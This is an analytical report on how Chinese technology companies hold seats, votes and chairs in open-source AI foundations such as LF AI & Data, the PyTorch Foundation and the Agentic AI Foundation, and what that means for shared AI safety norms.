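# Chinese technology companies in open-source AI foundations

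## How open-source AI foundations work and who has a say in them

Open-source software is published under a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute its code. Developers build and run much of today's artificial intelligence (AI) with such software, and competing companies often keep it in a non-profit foundation instead of leaving it with the company that first wrote it. The Linux Foundation, a US non-profit, houses open-source projects and the member-funded foundations built around them. Two of these foundations are for AI. LF AI & Data, which began in 2018 as the LF Deep Learning Foundation, covers AI in general. The PyTorch Foundation hosts PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training machine-learning models, and related projects such as vLLM, Ray and DeepSpeed.

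Chinese technology companies helped to found LF AI & Data and later joined the PyTorch Foundation. Huawei, ZTE, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and Cambricon have paid for membership in at least one of the two, alongside Western companies such as IBM, NVIDIA and Red Hat. The foundations might therefore be a lasting, low-profile place for Chinese and Western companies to settle technical safety norms. A technical safety norm is a shared practice, default, test or format that lowers the risk of harm from AI systems and that independent developers follow. Whether a foundation can produce one depends a good deal on who makes which decisions inside it.

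### Why companies put shared software in a foundation

PyTorch illustrates the usual reasons for moving a project to a foundation. Meta developed it and handed it to a new foundation in September 2022. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) promised neutral branding, fair treatment of contributors and "a clear separation between the business and technical governance". Rivals stood to gain from each. Anyone may copy open-source code, but the trademark owner decides who may use the name, and a company that builds its products on a competitor's framework has to worry about how the competitor will use that power. Under the PyTorch Foundation's charter, trademarks pass to the Linux Foundation or its holding entity, LF Projects, LLC, so no member can keep the name from another.

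The same reasoning applies to file formats, which are of little use unless competitors adopt them. ONNX is a format for moving a trained model from one program to another. Amazon, Facebook, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA were contributing to it by November 2019, when LF AI Foundation (2019) accepted it as a project and called the move a milestone in making it a vendor-neutral standard.

Members' fees go into one budget, which pays for expenses such as testing infrastructure, conferences and training. The Linux Foundation holds the funds and takes 9% of the first million dollars each year and 6% of the rest.

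Foundations also help companies address antitrust concerns. Competitors who meet regularly to coordinate their work can be suspected of fixing prices or dividing markets. A foundation gives them a written policy, agendas and minutes. In October 2020, LF AI Foundation (2020) showed its technical council a notice telling attendees to keep to the agenda and avoid anything that competition law prohibits. These measures don't exempt anyone from the law, but they make an ordinary technical meeting much easier for a company's lawyers to approve.

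All contributors and members work under the same rules. Engineers from Huawei and Meta contribute code to PyTorch under the same licence, and both keep their copyright. The founding charter of LF AI & Data and the current PyTorch charter both bar the governing board from seeking to exclude a member except on reasonable grounds that it applies to all members alike. On its face, this clause stops American members from voting Huawei out for being Chinese, but it offers no protection against US export law, which has restricted dealings with Huawei since 2019.

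### What members get, and what they do not

Companies pay different prices to join, depending on their membership tier. LF AI & Data has three tiers, and the PyTorch Foundation has four under the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, which contains the charter as amended in January 2026. The table's rule for General members' board seats comes from LF AI & Data's original charter, *The LF Deep Learning Foundation Charter* (Linux Foundation, 2018).

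| Foundation and tier | Yearly fee | Governing board | Technical advisory council |
|---|---|---|---|
| LF AI & Data, Premier | $150,000–170,000 | One seat | One vote |
| LF AI & Data, General | $10,000–60,000 | One shared seat per ten members, at most three | May observe |
| LF AI & Data, Associate (non-profits) | Free | None | May observe |
| PyTorch, Platinum | $350,000, for at least two years | One seat | One vote |
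| PyTorch, Gold | $150,000 | One shared seat per three members | One shared vote per three members |
| PyTorch, Silver | $5,000–75,000, by headcount | One shared seat per ten members, at most three | May observe |
| PyTorch, Associate (non-profits) | Free | One shared seat, if the board agrees | May observe |

The governing board approves the budget, elects officers and makes policy. It normally meets in private, each representative has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. The top tier has advantages beyond the guaranteed seat. Under the election rules of LF AI & Data (2024), only Premier members can supply the board's chair and treasurer. In the PyTorch Foundation, Gold and Silver members nominate people for their shared board seats, but the board chooses among the nominees, so smaller companies depend to some extent on the goodwill of the larger ones.

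The limits on the PyTorch board's powers matter more for safety norms than the powers themselves. The charter bars the board from technical management, including the rules for contributions, the promotion or removal of ordinary maintainers and the licence on the code. The one exception is that four-fifths of the board can remove or replace PyTorch's lead maintainer.

The technical advisory council sits between the board and the projects. In LF AI & Data, it consists of one representative from each Premier member and one from each of the more established projects. It can give another project a voting seat by a two-thirds vote, if the board agrees. It also coordinates work across projects but doesn't run any of them. According to LF AI & Data's *Technical Advisory Council (TAC)*, since December 2022 a representative who misses two meetings in a row loses the vote until they attend two in a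 row, so a company can pay for a Premier membership and still temporarily have no vote on the council.

Maintainers are the programmers with authority to accept or reject changes to the code. PyTorch has three levels of maintainers. Module maintainers look after particular parts of the code, core maintainers can overrule them, and the lead maintainer decides when the core maintainers cannot agree. The project's stated aim is that no company can "buy their way into" technical decisions. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals and keep them when they change jobs. When Soumith Chintala stepped down as lead, the core maintainers elected Alban Desmaison to replace him, according to PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change*.

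This is a real safeguard, but employers still matter. When Desmaison and Piotr Bialecki became core maintainers some time earlier, PyTorch listed the employers of all seven core maintainers. Five worked for Meta, one for NVIDIA and one for Fireworks.ai. Maintainers are chosen on merit, but merit here means years of work on the code, and Meta had paid for far more of that work than anyone else.

Committees and working groups are the most accessible part of the system. LF AI & Data publishes mailing lists and video-call registration links for its groups, most of which meet every two weeks. Voting is more restricted. In most of these committees, each member company has one vote, which its representative may cast only after attending three of the last four meetings. Premier members get the first chance to nominate a chair. The Outreach Committee, which handles publicity, holds meetings that are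 open to the public, but only Premier members can vote.

### How a safety default would pass through these bodies

Suppose an engineer at Tencent wants PyTorch to check every model file for a digital signature before loading it. The signature would show who published the model and that nobody had altered it since. PyTorch would refuse unsigned files unless the user switched the check off. (The proposal is invented.)

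She might begin with the Security working group, one of five described in the PyTorch Foundation's *The Next Chapter, Together* (2026). Its members could improve the design and help her find allies at other companies. She could propose code to PyTorch without the group's approval, and that approval would not by itself get the code merged.

Next she would have to open a public discussion on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, because the change would break existing programs. The maintainers responsible for loading models would review it. If they rejected it, she could try to persuade the core maintainers, who could also veto an approval. If the core maintainers were split, the lead would decide. This is the stage where the proposal could be rejected outright, and Tencent's membership fee, if it paid one, would not affect the outcome.

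The technical advisory council could encourage vLLM and Ray to adopt the same check, but each project has its own governance, so she would have to win the argument again in each. The governing board could pay for a signing service, but it could not order or forbid the change without replacing the lead maintainer, which would be an extraordinary response to a dispute about a default.

The process would be different if she wrote the signature checker as a separate project and offered it to LF AI & Data. Under the 2018 charter, the council and the board must both approve a new project, so either could reject it, though she could still publish it elsewhere. The charter also gives the board the stronger power to set up a conformance programme, which tests products against a project's specification. Such a programme, with a trademark for products that pass, is probably the closest a foundation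 like this can get to enforcement.

Even if the effort succeeded completely, the licence would still allow any company to delete the check and ship its own version. Defaults are powerful because most people never change them, but those with the strongest reasons to avoid a safety measure are the most likely to remove it.

No single Chinese or American member could impose or block a safety default. Influence over code comes mostly from engineers the maintainers already trust, and companies acquire such engineers slowly.

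### The founding of 2018 and the Chinese members

The Linux Foundation launched the LF Deep Learning Foundation on 26 March 2018 with ten founding members (Linux Foundation, 2018). Four were Chinese: Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ZTE. The other six were AT&T, Nokia, Amdocs, Tech Mahindra, Univa and B.Yond. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon were not founding members. Telecommunications companies and their suppliers made up much of the list. The first project, Acumos, was a platform for sharing AI models and came from AT&T and Tech Mahindra.

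LF Deep Learning's members wanted "a neutral space" for the makers of AI tools, according to the announcement in EEJournal, *The Linux Foundation and Open Source Community Members Launch LF Deep Learning* (2018). Baidu promised software for scheduling training jobs, and Tencent promised Angel, a machine-learning platform it had developed with Peking University. The stated goals were collaboration and faster adoption, not safety, so any safety role the foundation has acquired came later.

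Five more companies, including Intel, Red Hat and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, had joined by August (Linux Foundation, *LF Deep Learning Foundation Advances Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). In May 2019 the organisation renamed itself the LF AI Foundation because its work had outgrown deep learning (LF AI Foundation, 2019). In October 2020 it merged with ODPi, a non-profit for big-data software, and became LF AI & Data (Linux Foundation, *New AI & Data Foundation Combines Industry's Fastest-Growing Open Source Developments*, 2020).

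The Chinese members are in quite different businesses. Huawei and ZTE both make telecommunications equipment, and Huawei also makes phones and the Ascend line of AI chips. Baidu runs a search engine and develops PaddlePaddle, a framework that competes with PyTorch. Tencent is best known for the messaging service WeChat and for games. OPPO, a phone maker, became a Premier member of LF AI & Data in 2021. The newest members, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and Cambricon, joined the PyTorch Foundation in September 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). Alibaba Cloud develops the Qwen family of openly downloadable models, Cambricon designs AI chips, and Ant Group runs the payment service Alipay. Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba, according to The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members*, so the two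 are not fully independent voices in the foundation.

Futurewei, Huawei's research arm in the United States, is harder to count. It is a member of LF AI & Data separately from Huawei. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which is hostile to both companies, quoted lobbying disclosures by Futurewei's public-relations firms. A 2023 disclosure described Futurewei as a "wholly owned subsidiary" of Huawei, while one from 2025 described it as a US company and an "affiliate". LF AI & Data's *Governing Board* lists a representative from each company. The foundation's 2018 charter allowed only one company from a group under common majority ownership to appoint or nominate a board representative. The two seats fit that rule only if Huawei no longer owns more than half of Futurewei, or if the foundation has since changed or waived the rule. When judging influence, it is sensible to record both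 seats but treat them as one corporate interest.

Zilliz, the main developer of the Milvus database, is hard to classify by country. Gu (2020), in *Milvus*, introduced it as a Shanghai company and himself as a voting member of the technical advisory council. Zilliz now gives its headquarters as the San Francisco Bay Area and keeps an office in Shanghai. Counting it as Chinese throughout overstates the Chinese presence in recent years, but a count based on its current address misses a Chinese vote in 2020.

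### Three meanings of safety, and four tests

People in these foundations use "safety" and related terms for at least three different concerns. Trusted AI, or responsible AI, is about whether a system treats people fairly, makes decisions that someone can explain and behaves reliably. Software security is about protecting against attackers who steal data, tamper with files or spread malicious code. For example, the PyTorch Foundation took in Safetensors, a format for storing models, to reduce the security risks of loading and running them. The third concern is that highly capable models might help someone build a weapon, deceive the people overseeing them or act outside human control.

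A measure can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. The hypothetical signature check would stop a tampered file but would pass an authentic model that gives expert advice on making a pathogen. LF AI & Data currently has a workstream on responsible AI and a work group on machine-learning security and compliance, but no group named for the risks of highly capable models. Those risks may still come up in the existing groups. But an agreement between Huawei and IBM on how to document bias would be weak evidence that they could agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities.

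Four tests determine whether the foundations could be a lasting place for shared norms. One is whether Chinese companies hold seats and votes and attend often enough to keep them. This is the easiest to pass, since money is most of what a company needs. Another is whether they take part in safety work. Huawei has a strong commercial reason to make PyTorch run well on its own chips, and that kind of work should not count toward this test.

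Adoption is a harder standard to meet. Developers outside the working group have to use the result, either in their code or in how they release models. The group also has to survive political shocks such as new export controls, sanctions or a congressional investigation. Even if every laboratory used a test the group had written, it could still be a poor place to settle the next one if a single government order could remove half its members.

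## What membership, board and election records show

Holding seats is the easiest of the four tests to check, because the foundations publish lists of who sits on each body and LF AI & Data kept a record of its elections for six years. On these lists, Chinese companies have a strong position in LF AI & Data and a growing one in the PyTorch Foundation. They are weak in the Agentic AI Foundation, a newer Linux Foundation body for the open protocols and tools that AI agents use, whose founding members include OpenAI and Anthropic.

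### The chairs of LF AI & Data

The governing board elects its own chair. The LF AI & Data election record covers votes from April 2018 to March 2024, and the later names come from two listings of the board.

| Chair | Employer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mazin Gilbert | AT&T | Elected 9 April 2018, re-elected 28 March 2019 |
| Charles Xie | Zilliz | Elected 20 April 2020 |
| Junping Du | Huawei | Elected 17 November 2021, re-elected 21 November 2022 |
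| Meng Wei | ZTE | Elected May 2023, according to ZTE |
| Brad Topol | IBM | In office at some point after July 2025 |
| Zhipeng "Howard" Huang | Huawei | In office by May 2026 |

LF AI (2020) announced Xie's election a month after the vote. Xie ended up serving for about twenty months. In February 2021 the board moved its elections to October and November, so that new terms would begin in January, and kept its officers in place until the end of the year.

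Sources disagree about which office Meng won. According to ITWeb's *ZTE's Meng Wei elected chairman of governing board*, a press release from ZTE, he was elected chair with more than half the votes in an election that ran from 4 to 24 May. The foundation's record, in an entry dated 2 June 2023, lists him instead as elected representative for the General members. ZTE is probably right, because the entry says the vote took place on the governing board's mailing list. The board elects its chair there, while General members normally choose their representative on their own mailing list. The record has at least one similar error. It says the General members elected Francois Jezequel of Orange as treasurer in August 2020, although they had elected him as their representative in each of the two previous Augusts and Jonne Soininen of Nokia had won a new term as treasurer that April.

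The record stops too early to date Huang's election as chair. The LF AI & Data board listing of May 2026 lists him as chair, but another LF AI & Data page, *Governing Board, Elected Officers, & Staff*, lists Brad Topol of IBM as chair and Huang as an ordinary member. That page is undated, but it includes Databricks' hiring of another board member, Lisa Cao, in July 2025, so it was written after that. It is probably older than the May listing, because it gives Huang's job title as open source operations manager, while the May listing gives it as director. If so, Huang replaced Topol between July 2025 and May 2026. The board's calendar would put the vote in October or November 2025, though the board had already departed from that calendar when it elected Meng in May.

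### What the office is worth

A chair convenes the board and represents the foundation in public, but has few other powers. LF AI & Data's published rules allow a chair to ask the Linux Foundation to help the board resolve a tie, which is a much weaker power than a casting vote. A budget needs a majority vote at a meeting with at least half the representatives present. Du could have convened the board to discuss safety testing, but he needed other companies' votes to pay for it and the maintainers' consent to add it to software.

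The chair may also be less sought after than its title suggests. Officers are volunteers, as LF AI & Data noted when it announced its 2023 leaders. When nominations for treasurer opened in November 2021, nobody came forward, and the post was still vacant when the record ended. Only Premier members can supply the chair, and in early 2020 half of the companies with a vote on the technical advisory council were Chinese, so a chair from a Chinese company was about as likely as not that year, even if nobody campaigned for one.

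The record lists little beyond the winners. It links to full results for only one election, the 2020 vote for chair of the technical council, so it doesn't show who ran against Du or which companies supported him. In January 2022, six of the twelve Premier members were Chinese. With all twelve voting, those six could block a proposal but not pass one. Du won his second term that November, when Huawei had been on the US Entity List for more than three years. The listing requires exporters to get a licence before sending Huawei controlled items. Either some Western representatives voted for Du or none of them cared enough to stop him. IBM and SAS, two American software companies, were Premier members before and after that vote, so the result is modest evidence of trust, or at least of indifference.

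Chinese companies have been especially successful in winning the chair of the Outreach Committee, which handles publicity. Jessica Kim of Huawei became chair in September 2019. Charlotte Hu, who directed the community around Huawei's AI framework, MindSpore, took over for 2022, as LF AI & Data announced. Jerry Tan of 4Paradigm, a Beijing company that sells AI software to businesses, followed in 2023, and Richard Bian of Ant Group won the post in March 2024.

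The technical advisory council, which is closer to anything that could become a safety norm, has usually been chaired by people from outside Chinese companies. Ofer Hermoni of Amdocs was the first chair, followed by Jim Spohrer for the ONNX project and Nancy Rausch of SAS. Ezequiel Lanza of Intel and Adam Miller of Red Hat have chaired it more recently. The partial exception is Vini Jaiswal, whom the council elected in February 2024 when she worked for TikTok, then a subsidiary of the Chinese company ByteDance. The case for counting her as a chair from a Chinese company is weak, because LF AI & Data introduced her mainly through her work on American data projects such as Apache Spark and Delta Lake, and the council's own list gave TikTok's country as the United States.

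### Who left and who stayed

Premier members have a voting representative on every committee, as LF AI & Data noted when IBM upgraded in 2020. The technical council's voter lists are therefore a fair proxy for who was paying for top-tier membership. Three lists survive, each from a different year. The earliest is undated but still shows Hermoni as chair, so it predates May 2020.

| Date of list | Companies with a vote | Chinese companies among them |
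|---|---|---|
| Before May 2020 | 10 | Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zilliz, ZTE |
| January 2022 | 12 | Baidu, Huawei, OPPO, Tencent, Zilliz, ZTE |
| Mid-2024 | 14 | 4Paradigm, Huawei, OPPO, ZTE |

Baidu and Tencent left the Premier tier of LF AI & Data sometime between the January 2022 member list and the middle of 2024. The lists omit General members except TikTok, which had a vote in 2024, presumably because Jaiswal was chair. So Baidu and Tencent may have moved to a cheaper tier or left the foundation.

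Tencent may still have had a vote on the council after it stopped paying for the Premier tier, because its Angel project was established enough to have its own. In January 2022, Bruce Tao held both Tencent's vote and Angel's. Angel still had its vote in mid-2024, so if Tencent's engineers were still running the project, the company had given up one of its two votes and kept the other for free. Zilliz had also left the Premier tier by then, but its database, Milvus, kept a seat.

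Counting projects as well as companies makes the decline in Chinese votes look steeper. Chinese companies and projects had eight of the council's nineteen votes in January 2022. By mid-2024 they had six of twenty-six, or seven with TikTok. This is only partly because three companies left. The council was also growing, and AWS, Databricks, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA had votes in 2024 but not two years earlier.

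LF AI & Data (2021) welcomed OPPO as a Premier member with a board seat in June 2021, and OPPO was still a Premier member three years later. No one from OPPO appears on the board page written after July 2025 or on the May 2026 listing. Every Premier member may appoint a director, so OPPO has most likely given up its Premier membership, although it could be paying for a seat and leaving it empty. 4Paradigm disappeared from the records over the same period.

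DiDi joined in 2018 and never rose above General membership. It last appears as a non-voting member in an LF AI & Data Outreach Committee list. That list includes Galgotias University, which joined in January 2021, so DiDi stayed for at least two and a half years. It probably had little influence in the foundation.

Three non-Chinese founding members, AT&T, Nokia and Tech Mahindra, also left the Premier tier between 2022 and 2024. Of the ten companies that founded the organisation in 2018, only Huawei and ZTE had people on its board in May 2026. This is some evidence that the foundation is a lasting place for Chinese participation, though it rests on only two companies. Huawei stayed even though it had more reason than most to expect trouble from the US government, while several companies with no such concern left.

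Some of the people have stayed even longer than their employers. The LF AI & Data list from before May 2020 names Huang as the voter for Huawei, Meng for ZTE and Du for Tencent. Huang and Meng still represented the same companies six years later, and Du later moved to Huawei and became chair of the board. Tan spent ten years at Baidu, where he helped set up the foundation's predecessor, before he chaired the Outreach Committee for 4Paradigm. Open-source managers in China evidently form a fairly small profession, and a company's departure doesn't always remove the person who knew how to deal with the other members. That familiarity is useful in negotiations, but it depends on a handful of people who could retire or change careers.

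These lists show little about how often anyone attended. The council introduced its attendance rule to reach a quorum more reliably. In mid-2024, Ericsson and Microsoft both had votes but no named representative to cast them. The meetings started at 6 a.m. in California, which is a late but manageable 9 or 10 p.m. in China. The council has sometimes done more to accommodate its Chinese members, for example by cancelling its 30 January 2020 meeting for Chinese New Year.

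### The board in May 2026

The May 2026 listing has two people from Red Hat and one each from Huawei, ZTE, Futurewei, IBM, NVIDIA and Databricks. Chinese companies have two of the eight places, or three if Futurewei is counted.

One of Red Hat's two people on the board may not have a vote. Adam Miller has a vote as chair of the technical council. Cara Delia chairs the Outreach Committee, and under the rules on an LF AI & Data committee page, its chair attends the board without a vote unless they are separately a board member. If Delia isn't, the three seats would be three of seven voting seats.

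Either way, the Chinese members' share is larger than before because the board shrank. The board page that shows Topol as chair lists eleven people, including two from Intel and one each from AWS and the database company Neo4j. Assuming that page is the older one, all four had left by May 2026. Huang chairs a body in which his side has more weight, but any norm it adopted would start with fewer large companies behind it.

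Besides holding the chair, Huang is Huawei's alternate on the technical council, so he can follow a proposal from the technical discussion to the vote on funding. Outside the foundation, Meng chaired a working group on machine learning in future networks at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards. He has also been a vice-chair in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese association. Someone with his posts could carry a draft from one organisation to another, but the board page doesn't record him doing so.

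Anni Lai, who runs open-source operations and marketing at Futurewei from Silicon Valley, is the most interesting of the three for safety. LF AI & Data announced Futurewei as a General member, a tier whose members share board seats. According to the foundation, Lai then became the board's second General Member Representative. She is the only such representative on the May 2026 listing. In principle she represents every company in the tier, not just Futurewei, whereas Huang's seat belongs to Huawei.

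She also co-chairs the Generative AI Commons, the foundation's initiative on open generative AI. LF AI & Data announced in 2024 that participants had elected her chair, with Alexy Khrabrov of IBM as vice-chair, and described promoting ethical practice as part of the job. She now shares the post with another IBM employee, Arnaud Le Hors. Because the Commons contains the foundation's workstream on responsible AI, this is the position closest to safety work held by anyone from the Huawei group. Tencent staff had a comparable role on the earlier Trusted AI Committee. A shared norm would need this kind of joint leadership by Futurewei and IBM, but the arrangement doesn't show how much of the drafting either of them did.

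### Three Chinese seats at the PyTorch Foundation

Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in October 2023 as a Premier member, then the name for the top tier. Huawei's board seat went to Fred Li, who heads its open-source development team for computing (PyTorch Foundation, 2023). He still holds the seat, and he also represented Huawei on the board of LF AI & Data for a time.

Three Chinese companies joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2026, but a count of press releases would give four because Alibaba Cloud was announced twice. The foundation had announced it as a Platinum member by late May, with Junhua Wang on the governing board and Tao Ma on the technical advisory council. On 8 September, at the first PyTorch Conference China in Shanghai, the Linux Foundation presented it again alongside two new members, Cambricon at the Platinum level and Ant Group at Gold.

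The Shanghai event gave the new members a good deal of publicity, and the announcement lists five keynote talks by Chinese companies. Alibaba Cloud described how it serves its Qwen models across several computing clusters, Cambricon spoke about making PyTorch work equally well on any chip, and Huawei covered its Ascend chips and the links between Chinese and foreign software. Ant Group's two talks came closest to safety. They covered how to build a secure environment for AI agents from existing tools that isolate a program from the rest of the machine. Such isolation is a real safety measure because it limits the damage an agent can do if it goes wrong or an attacker takes it over. But a conference talk doesn't commit anyone to a shared practice, and the announcement mentions no agreement on testing or releasing models.

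By October 2026 the PyTorch Foundation listed thirteen people on its governing board. Three came from Chinese companies: Fred Li of Huawei, Junhua Wang of Alibaba Cloud and Jin Wang of Cambricon. The chair was Andrew Wafaa of Arm, the British chip designer. Ant Group, a Gold member, had no seat of its own because Gold members share one. Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, held that seat, so Ant would have to raise issues through him or win the seat when it next came up.

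Chinese directors hold three of the board's thirteen seats. A simple majority takes seven votes, so they would need four allies to fund a safety project. They would have more power over the removal of PyTorch's lead maintainer, a decision that should almost never arise. Removal takes four-fifths of the board, or eleven of thirteen votes if every director has one, so the three could block it by voting together. Two Chinese directors on a board of twelve could not have blocked it, so Cambricon's arrival gave the Chinese members a veto over the board's one direct power over the code, provided they agreed with each other.

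Directors from Chinese companies might often not vote together on the PyTorch board. Huawei and Cambricon sell competing AI chips, and Alibaba has launched its own accelerators. Their directors share an interest with AMD and Intel, which also have seats, in making PyTorch less dependent on NVIDIA's hardware. On chip support, the main division may be between NVIDIA and everyone else. A safety proposal could split the board differently, and counting directors by nationality wouldn't predict either split very well.

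Careers also complicate the count by country. Junhua Wang joined Alibaba after more than twenty years at Microsoft, where he co-founded the team behind DeepSpeed, a tool for training large models that is now one of the foundation's projects. Olatunji Ruwase of Snowflake, who represents DeepSpeed on the technical council, also describes himself as one of its founders at Microsoft. Alibaba's director and DeepSpeed's American representative therefore come from the same team. Membership lists do not record such contacts, which may help cooperation more than a formal seat does.

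The PyTorch Foundation listed nine people on its technical advisory council in July 2026, including Tao Ma of Alibaba Cloud and Yikun Jiang of Huawei. In September, Cambricon gained the right to a seat. If it has filled the seat and nothing else has changed, the Chinese share has risen from two in nine to three in ten. The true share of votes is probably lower, because every Platinum member may send a voting representative and the July list was shorter than the number of Platinum members and projects would allow. Western companies could therefore add votes by filling places they already have. The council meets monthly, and anyone may attend.

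Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon should keep their new board seats until 2028, if the law allows it, because platinum members commit to at least two years. That commitment means each company has promised at least $700,000. The Chinese members of this board joined more recently than those in LF AI & Data, but they are paying more.

### Gold seats at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation governs projects for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. The best known of these projects is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for models to connect to outside tools and data. The foundation would be a sensible place for companies to write a shared rule on how an agent should ask permission before it spends money or deletes a file.

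Huawei and Lenovo joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 24 February 2026, among eighteen new Gold members that included JPMorgan Chase, Red Hat and Hitachi (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The two companies were the foundation's first Chinese members, according to tech360.tv. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reports that Alibaba joined as a Gold member in August, when membership reached 247 organisations.

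Gold membership in the Agentic AI Foundation doesn't come with a board vote. Under the terms the foundation published in October 2026, a Gold member pays $200,000 a year, or $220,000 if it isn't already in the Linux Foundation. It may nominate someone for a shared Gold seat, which the members fill by election. An earlier version of the terms, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, listed full voting rights on governance and policy only under Platinum. At least twenty-five companies became Gold members between February and August 2026, so Huawei, Lenovo and Alibaba together would be a small minority of those competing for the shared seat.

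A company that wanted a guaranteed board seat at the Agentic AI Foundation could not get one by paying more, because the foundation has only eight Platinum places, at $350,000 each, and lists the tier as unavailable. Huawei's membership gives it only the right to stand for election to the board. The membership costs $50,000 more than a guaranteed board seat at LF AI & Data, which is $150,000 for a company already in the Linux Foundation, according to LF AI & Data's price list.

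Working groups are more open. Under the October terms, Gold and Silver members are eligible to chair or co-chair them, and Silver members may propose new ones. An engineer from Huawei or Alibaba could therefore lead the drafting on agent permissions, although only Platinum members are promised direct input on policy and new projects.

The Agentic AI Foundation also includes the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which appears on the board of the PyTorch Foundation or LF AI & Data. Tech360.tv lists both among the founding members, along with Google and Microsoft. The board's chair, David Nalley, works for AWS, and the foundation lists an intellectual-property lawyer from Anthropic under its governing board. Google also has a director at the PyTorch Foundation.

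These records count against the idea that the foundations bring the two countries' AI industries together. Chinese companies have the most formal influence in LF AI & Data, where the American companies on the board are IBM, Red Hat, NVIDIA and Databricks, none of which trains the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do, belong to a foundation in which no Chinese company has a guaranteed vote. The PyTorch Foundation is between the two, with Google and three Chinese directors on its board.

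The Agentic AI Foundation has one advantage for safety work in that its membership goes beyond industry. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, joined as a Silver member in the same intake as Huawei. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, joined at the same time as Alibaba. Neither group has much formal power, but both can take part in working groups, as can the Chinese companies.

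### The Chinese model developers who are absent

Much of the interest in a shared forum for safety norms comes from the Chinese companies that build capable models. Alibaba belongs to two of the three foundations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which have all released powerful models that anyone can download, are harder to find in the foundations' records.

None of the three was among the new members that the Agentic AI Foundation named in February or August 2026. They were also not among the four new Gold members in the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), which covers the May intake. They are absent from the boards of LF AI & Data and the PyTorch Foundation and from the technical councils' lists of voters. One of them could still have a cheap lower-tier membership, which these lists mostly leave out, but that would bring at most a share of a board seat.

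ByteDance's name doesn't appear on any of the same lists, but its subsidiary TikTok was a General member of LF AI & Data in 2024 and, through Jaiswal, briefly chaired the technical council. That made TikTok more prominent there than most companies paying for the top tier. By May 2026, TikTok had no one on the board, and the council chair had passed to Intel and then to Red Hat.

LF AI & Data has had one Chinese research laboratory as a member, though it may have since left. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that trains and publishes models, joined as a non-voting Associate member at the end of 2022 (LF AI & Data, 2022). PrimiHub, a small Beijing company, joined as a General member at the same time.

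The absence of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu matters more for norms that companies must choose to follow than for norms built into software. All three can use PyTorch or MCP without being members, so a safer default in that software would reach them too. An agreement about how to test a model before release would need someone at each company to decide to follow it, and these companies have no representatives in the discussions.

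## What the Trusted AI Committee's records show

LF AI & Data's Trusted AI Committee is the best-documented case of a Chinese company taking part in safety work at one of these foundations. Tencent held one of the committee's three chairs from 2019, and the committee's minutes, participant lists and slides make it possible to check how active Tencent was in that role.

### Three chairs and seven organisations

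The Trusted AI Committee began as the AI Ethics Committee. The technical council's agendas, which LF AI & Data publishes, use that name in June 2019 and "Trusted AI" by late August. An early LF AI & Data page lists one chair for each of three regions: Animesh Singh of IBM for North America, Souad Ouali of the French telecom company Orange for Europe, and Jeff Cao of Tencent for Asia. Seven organisations took part at first: AT&T, Amdocs, Ericsson, IBM, Orange, Tech Mahindra and Tencent, the only one of the foundation's Chinese founding members to do so. A later LF AI & Data list adds Wenjing Chu of Futurewei as a participant.

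The committee planned to write policies and guidelines, recruit existing open-source projects on trusted AI, and standardise the field's vocabulary. Its most ambitious aim was to create a badge or certificate for projects that met its guidelines, because projects would have had to pass some kind of test to earn it.

The committee's subject areas were fairness, explainability, robustness (detecting tampering with a model or its data) and lineage (tracking where data and models come from). None concerned dangerous capabilities or AI systems acting outside human control.

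LF AI & Data published detailed notes that Jim Spohrer of IBM took on a call on 19 September 2019. The committee split into a principles group under Ouali and a technical group under Romeo Kienzler of IBM Switzerland, and Tencent joined both. The technical group planned a demonstration that would combine Tencent's Angel platform with Acumos and with IBM's toolkit for finding bias. Cao suggested a colleague who could help.

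Two weeks later the technical group had nothing concrete to report. In November, Kienzler was due to show the IBM toolkit working with Apache NiFi, a program for moving data between systems. Angel doesn't appear in the later agendas. The original plan was modest, but it would have used an American bias test on Chinese software.

### How often Tencent attended

Nine meetings have attendance lists. They come from Spohrer's notes and from LF AI & Data's *Principles Working Group* and *GAC Responsible AI Workstream*, which contains the committee's minutes.

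| Date | Group | People listed | From a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2019 | Committee | 11 | Jeff Cao, Tencent |
| 3 October 2019 | Committee | 6 | Han Xiao, Tencent |
| 17 October 2019 | Committee | 10 | Han Xiao, Tencent |
| 23 January 2020 | Committee | 10 | None |
| 29 April 2020 | Principles group | 6 | Jeff Cao, Tencent |
| 13 May 2020 | Principles group | 6 | None |
| 9 July 2020 | Principles group | 4 | None |
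| 25 November 2020 | Principles group | 5 | None |
| 8 February 2023 | Committee | 6 | None |

Four of the nine meetings had an attendee from a Chinese company, in each case one person from Tencent. The last of the four took place more than nine months before the foundation announced its principles. Tencent's involvement seems to have depended on Cao and Xiao personally. In October 2019, Xiao told the committee that the two were still trying to interest Tencent's open-source office and its developers.

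Nat Subramanian of Tech Mahindra said on the September 2019 call that people in China had the most difficulty with the proposed meeting times. The committee settled on 10 a.m. in New York, which is 10 p.m. in Shenzhen for most of the year. In mid-2020 the principles group met an hour later, according to LF AI & Data. Early in 2021, after finishing the principles, the group moved its meetings to 9 or 10 a.m., which LF AI & Data said was "to make it easier for participants in Asia to join". By the spring it was meeting at 11:30 a.m., or 11:30 p.m. in Beijing.

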